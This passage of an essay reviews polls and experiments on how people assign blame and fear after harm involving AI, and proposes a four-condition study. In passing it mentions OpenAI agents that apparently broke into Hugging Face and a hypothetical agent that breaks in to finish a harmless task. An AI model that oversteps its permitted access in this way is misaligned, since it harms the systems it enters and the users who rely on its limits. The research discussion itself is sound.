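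None of these polls asked Canadians how responsible the shooter and OpenAI each were. A useful question would ask people to rate each separately rather than choose one culprit, because someone can hold the shooter fully responsible and still think OpenAI should have called the police.

### Misuse by people and AI acting alone

A Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 included the closest thing to a direct test of what people fear. It found that 52% of respondents were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll took place two months after the Hugging Face break-in, and in the same month that the press reported further incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Recent news had not made autonomous agents the greater fear, but without an earlier poll asking the same question, it is unclear whether the 33% had grown.

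CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) covers two fears separately, based on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most respondents worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and a larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Many must have worried about both, which a forced choice between the two fears can hide.

People who fear human attackers also tend to support controlling the technology. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 52% mainly feared human misuse, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. At least 38% of respondents (52 + 86 − 100) must therefore have held both views, or almost three quarters of those who mainly feared human misuse. This is the best polling evidence for the fourth premise, that people concerned about an attack worry about the instrument as well as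 the attacker.

The evidence is limited because respondents were thinking about possible future harm and had no culprit to be angry with. They could also support safety standards in a telephone interview without giving anything up. Distrust of AI companies may matter as much as fear of the technology, since 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

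In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults in October 2026, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. "AI hacking" could mean a criminal using an AI tool or an AI agent hacking without being told to, so the result does not show which one respondents had in mind.

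Americans also expected AI-enabled attacks before any became well known. In a Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, nearly nine in ten thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reported these results a month before Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign. An event that most people already expect should have less signal value than a surprise, which may be one reason the polls moved so little.

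Americans wanted both safety and a lead over rivals. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, and 23% said the reverse. In the same week, CBS News found that most Americans thought the country must develop AI faster than China. A politician could cite either result after a foreign attack. Both can be right, because Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between the two aims and CBS did not.

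In January 2026, 59% of respondents told Fox News that AI was moving too quickly. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The five-point difference could easily come from the different wording and samples, so the two polls don't establish that concern rose.

### Sharing blame between a driver and an AI assistant

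Experiments can show more clearly than polls whether people blame a machine that someone else was using. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people online about a driver with an AI assistant that could warn of danger. Each participant read one version of the story, in which the assistant was either active or inactive, it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the car either crashed or avoided a crash. A separate group of 194 people read the crash story with an ordinary warning device in place of the AI.

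Participants rated, on a scale from −100 to 100, how much they agreed that the driver and the assistant were responsible. The table shows how the average ratings changed when the assistant was active rather than inactive.

| Story | Driver | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, crash | −28 | +47 |
| AI assistant, crash avoided | −43 | +137 |
| Ordinary device, crash | −17 (not significant) | −14 (not significant) |

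People treated a car's AI assistant as partly responsible even though they described it as a tool. They still gave the driver most of the blame for a crash, rating the driver 68 points higher than the active AI. When the car avoided a crash, they gave the driver and the AI about equal credit. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or only vibrated, so a human-sounding voice does not explain the result.

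The experiment is stronger evidence that people hold an AI responsible than that its presence makes them hold the driver less responsible. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI and by 17 with the ordinary device, which is not a large gap. The 17-point fall was not significant in Longin and colleagues' statistical model, but far fewer participants read about the ordinary device, which made a real effect harder to detect. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people to them at random.

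The assistant in these stories only gave warnings. Longin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people judged AI systems to be as responsible as humans when the systems made traffic decisions alone or with a person. They argue that presenting a machine as autonomous makes it easier for people to give it a moral role. If so, calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" after the Hugging Face break-in should have led people to blame the AI more.

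### From careless drivers to deliberate attackers

These findings may not carry over to deliberate crimes. A driver who crashes didn't mean to, so people look for other causes. A murderer clearly intends harm, and experiments by Ames and Fiske and others suggest that people would therefore direct their blame at him and want him punished. They could then blame the AI much less than they would after a car crash.

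There are also reasons to expect people to blame the AI more. The driving assistant was designed to prevent harm, whereas a chatbot that answers questions about where to attack helps cause it. Blaming the user also need not reduce the blame people assign to the AI. Participants rated the driver and the assistant on separate scales, and on such scales a malicious user could receive the highest possible rating without lowering the AI's.

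Blaming an AI assistant is also different from blaming its maker. Participants rated the driver and the assistant but not the manufacturer, while the lawsuits after Tumbler Ridge and Florida State University were against OpenAI. Some people who blame "the AI" may mean the company, while others may blame the machine itself and so blame the company less. To find out, an experiment would have to ask about the user, the AI and the company separately.

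Longin and colleagues measured blame rather than fear, and only once, just after people had read a short story. Their study supports one step in the fourth premise, that people can hold an AI tool partly responsible for harm. It provides little evidence about whether an attack would make people want AI controlled a year later.

### An experiment with four causes

None of the studies described here varies only whether someone intended a harm caused by AI. Researchers could test the effect of intent by telling all participants that an AI agent had disabled a hospital's computers for three days and that two patients had died. Each participant would then read one of four explanations, chosen at random.

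| Cause | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Malicious user | A customer told the agent to attack the hospital |
| Foreign state | A foreign intelligence service told the agent to attack the hospital |
| Malfunction | A software fault made the agent delete files |
| Unordered act | The agent broke in to finish a harmless task that its user had set |

A fifth group would read about something unrelated, to show how opinion changes without any incident. In each of the four main groups, half of the stories would describe a company that had ignored a warning, and the other half a company that had received none. The researchers could then separate the effect of intent from that of negligence.

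Participants would rate how afraid they felt, how likely another incident was, and how responsible the user, the company and the AI were. They would also rate their support for punishing the attackers, regulating AI companies, limiting the development of more powerful models, and building more AI for defence. If the fourth premise is right, the two attacks should increase support for controlling AI about as much as the malfunction does. If attackers draw concern away from the technology, the attacks should increase fear and support for punishment but have less effect on support for regulation.

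Such an experiment would need to interview people again after one month, six months and a year, since only the last interview could show lasting concern. It would also need a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, which is 392 for a difference of 0.2. If the difference halved to 0.1 by the last interview, the researchers would need 1,568 people in each group at that point. Allowing for 30% to drop out, they would have to start with 2,240 per group, or 11,200 across five groups.

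Even with a bigger sample, the follow-up could not easily measure lasting concern, because researchers normally have to tell participants soon afterwards that a story was invented, and few people will stay worried about an attack that never happened. One solution is to use a real incident and vary only which true facts people read. For the Hugging Face break-in, one group could read mainly about the agents' choices and another about OpenAI's mistakes. But this would test the effect of how an event is described rather than what caused it, and many participants would already have heard of the break-in.

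Another solution is to recruit a large panel now and ask its members the same questions every month. Researchers could then compare each member's answers before and after the next serious attack or accident. They could not choose the event or hold the harm constant, so they would still need the experiment to isolate the effect of intent.
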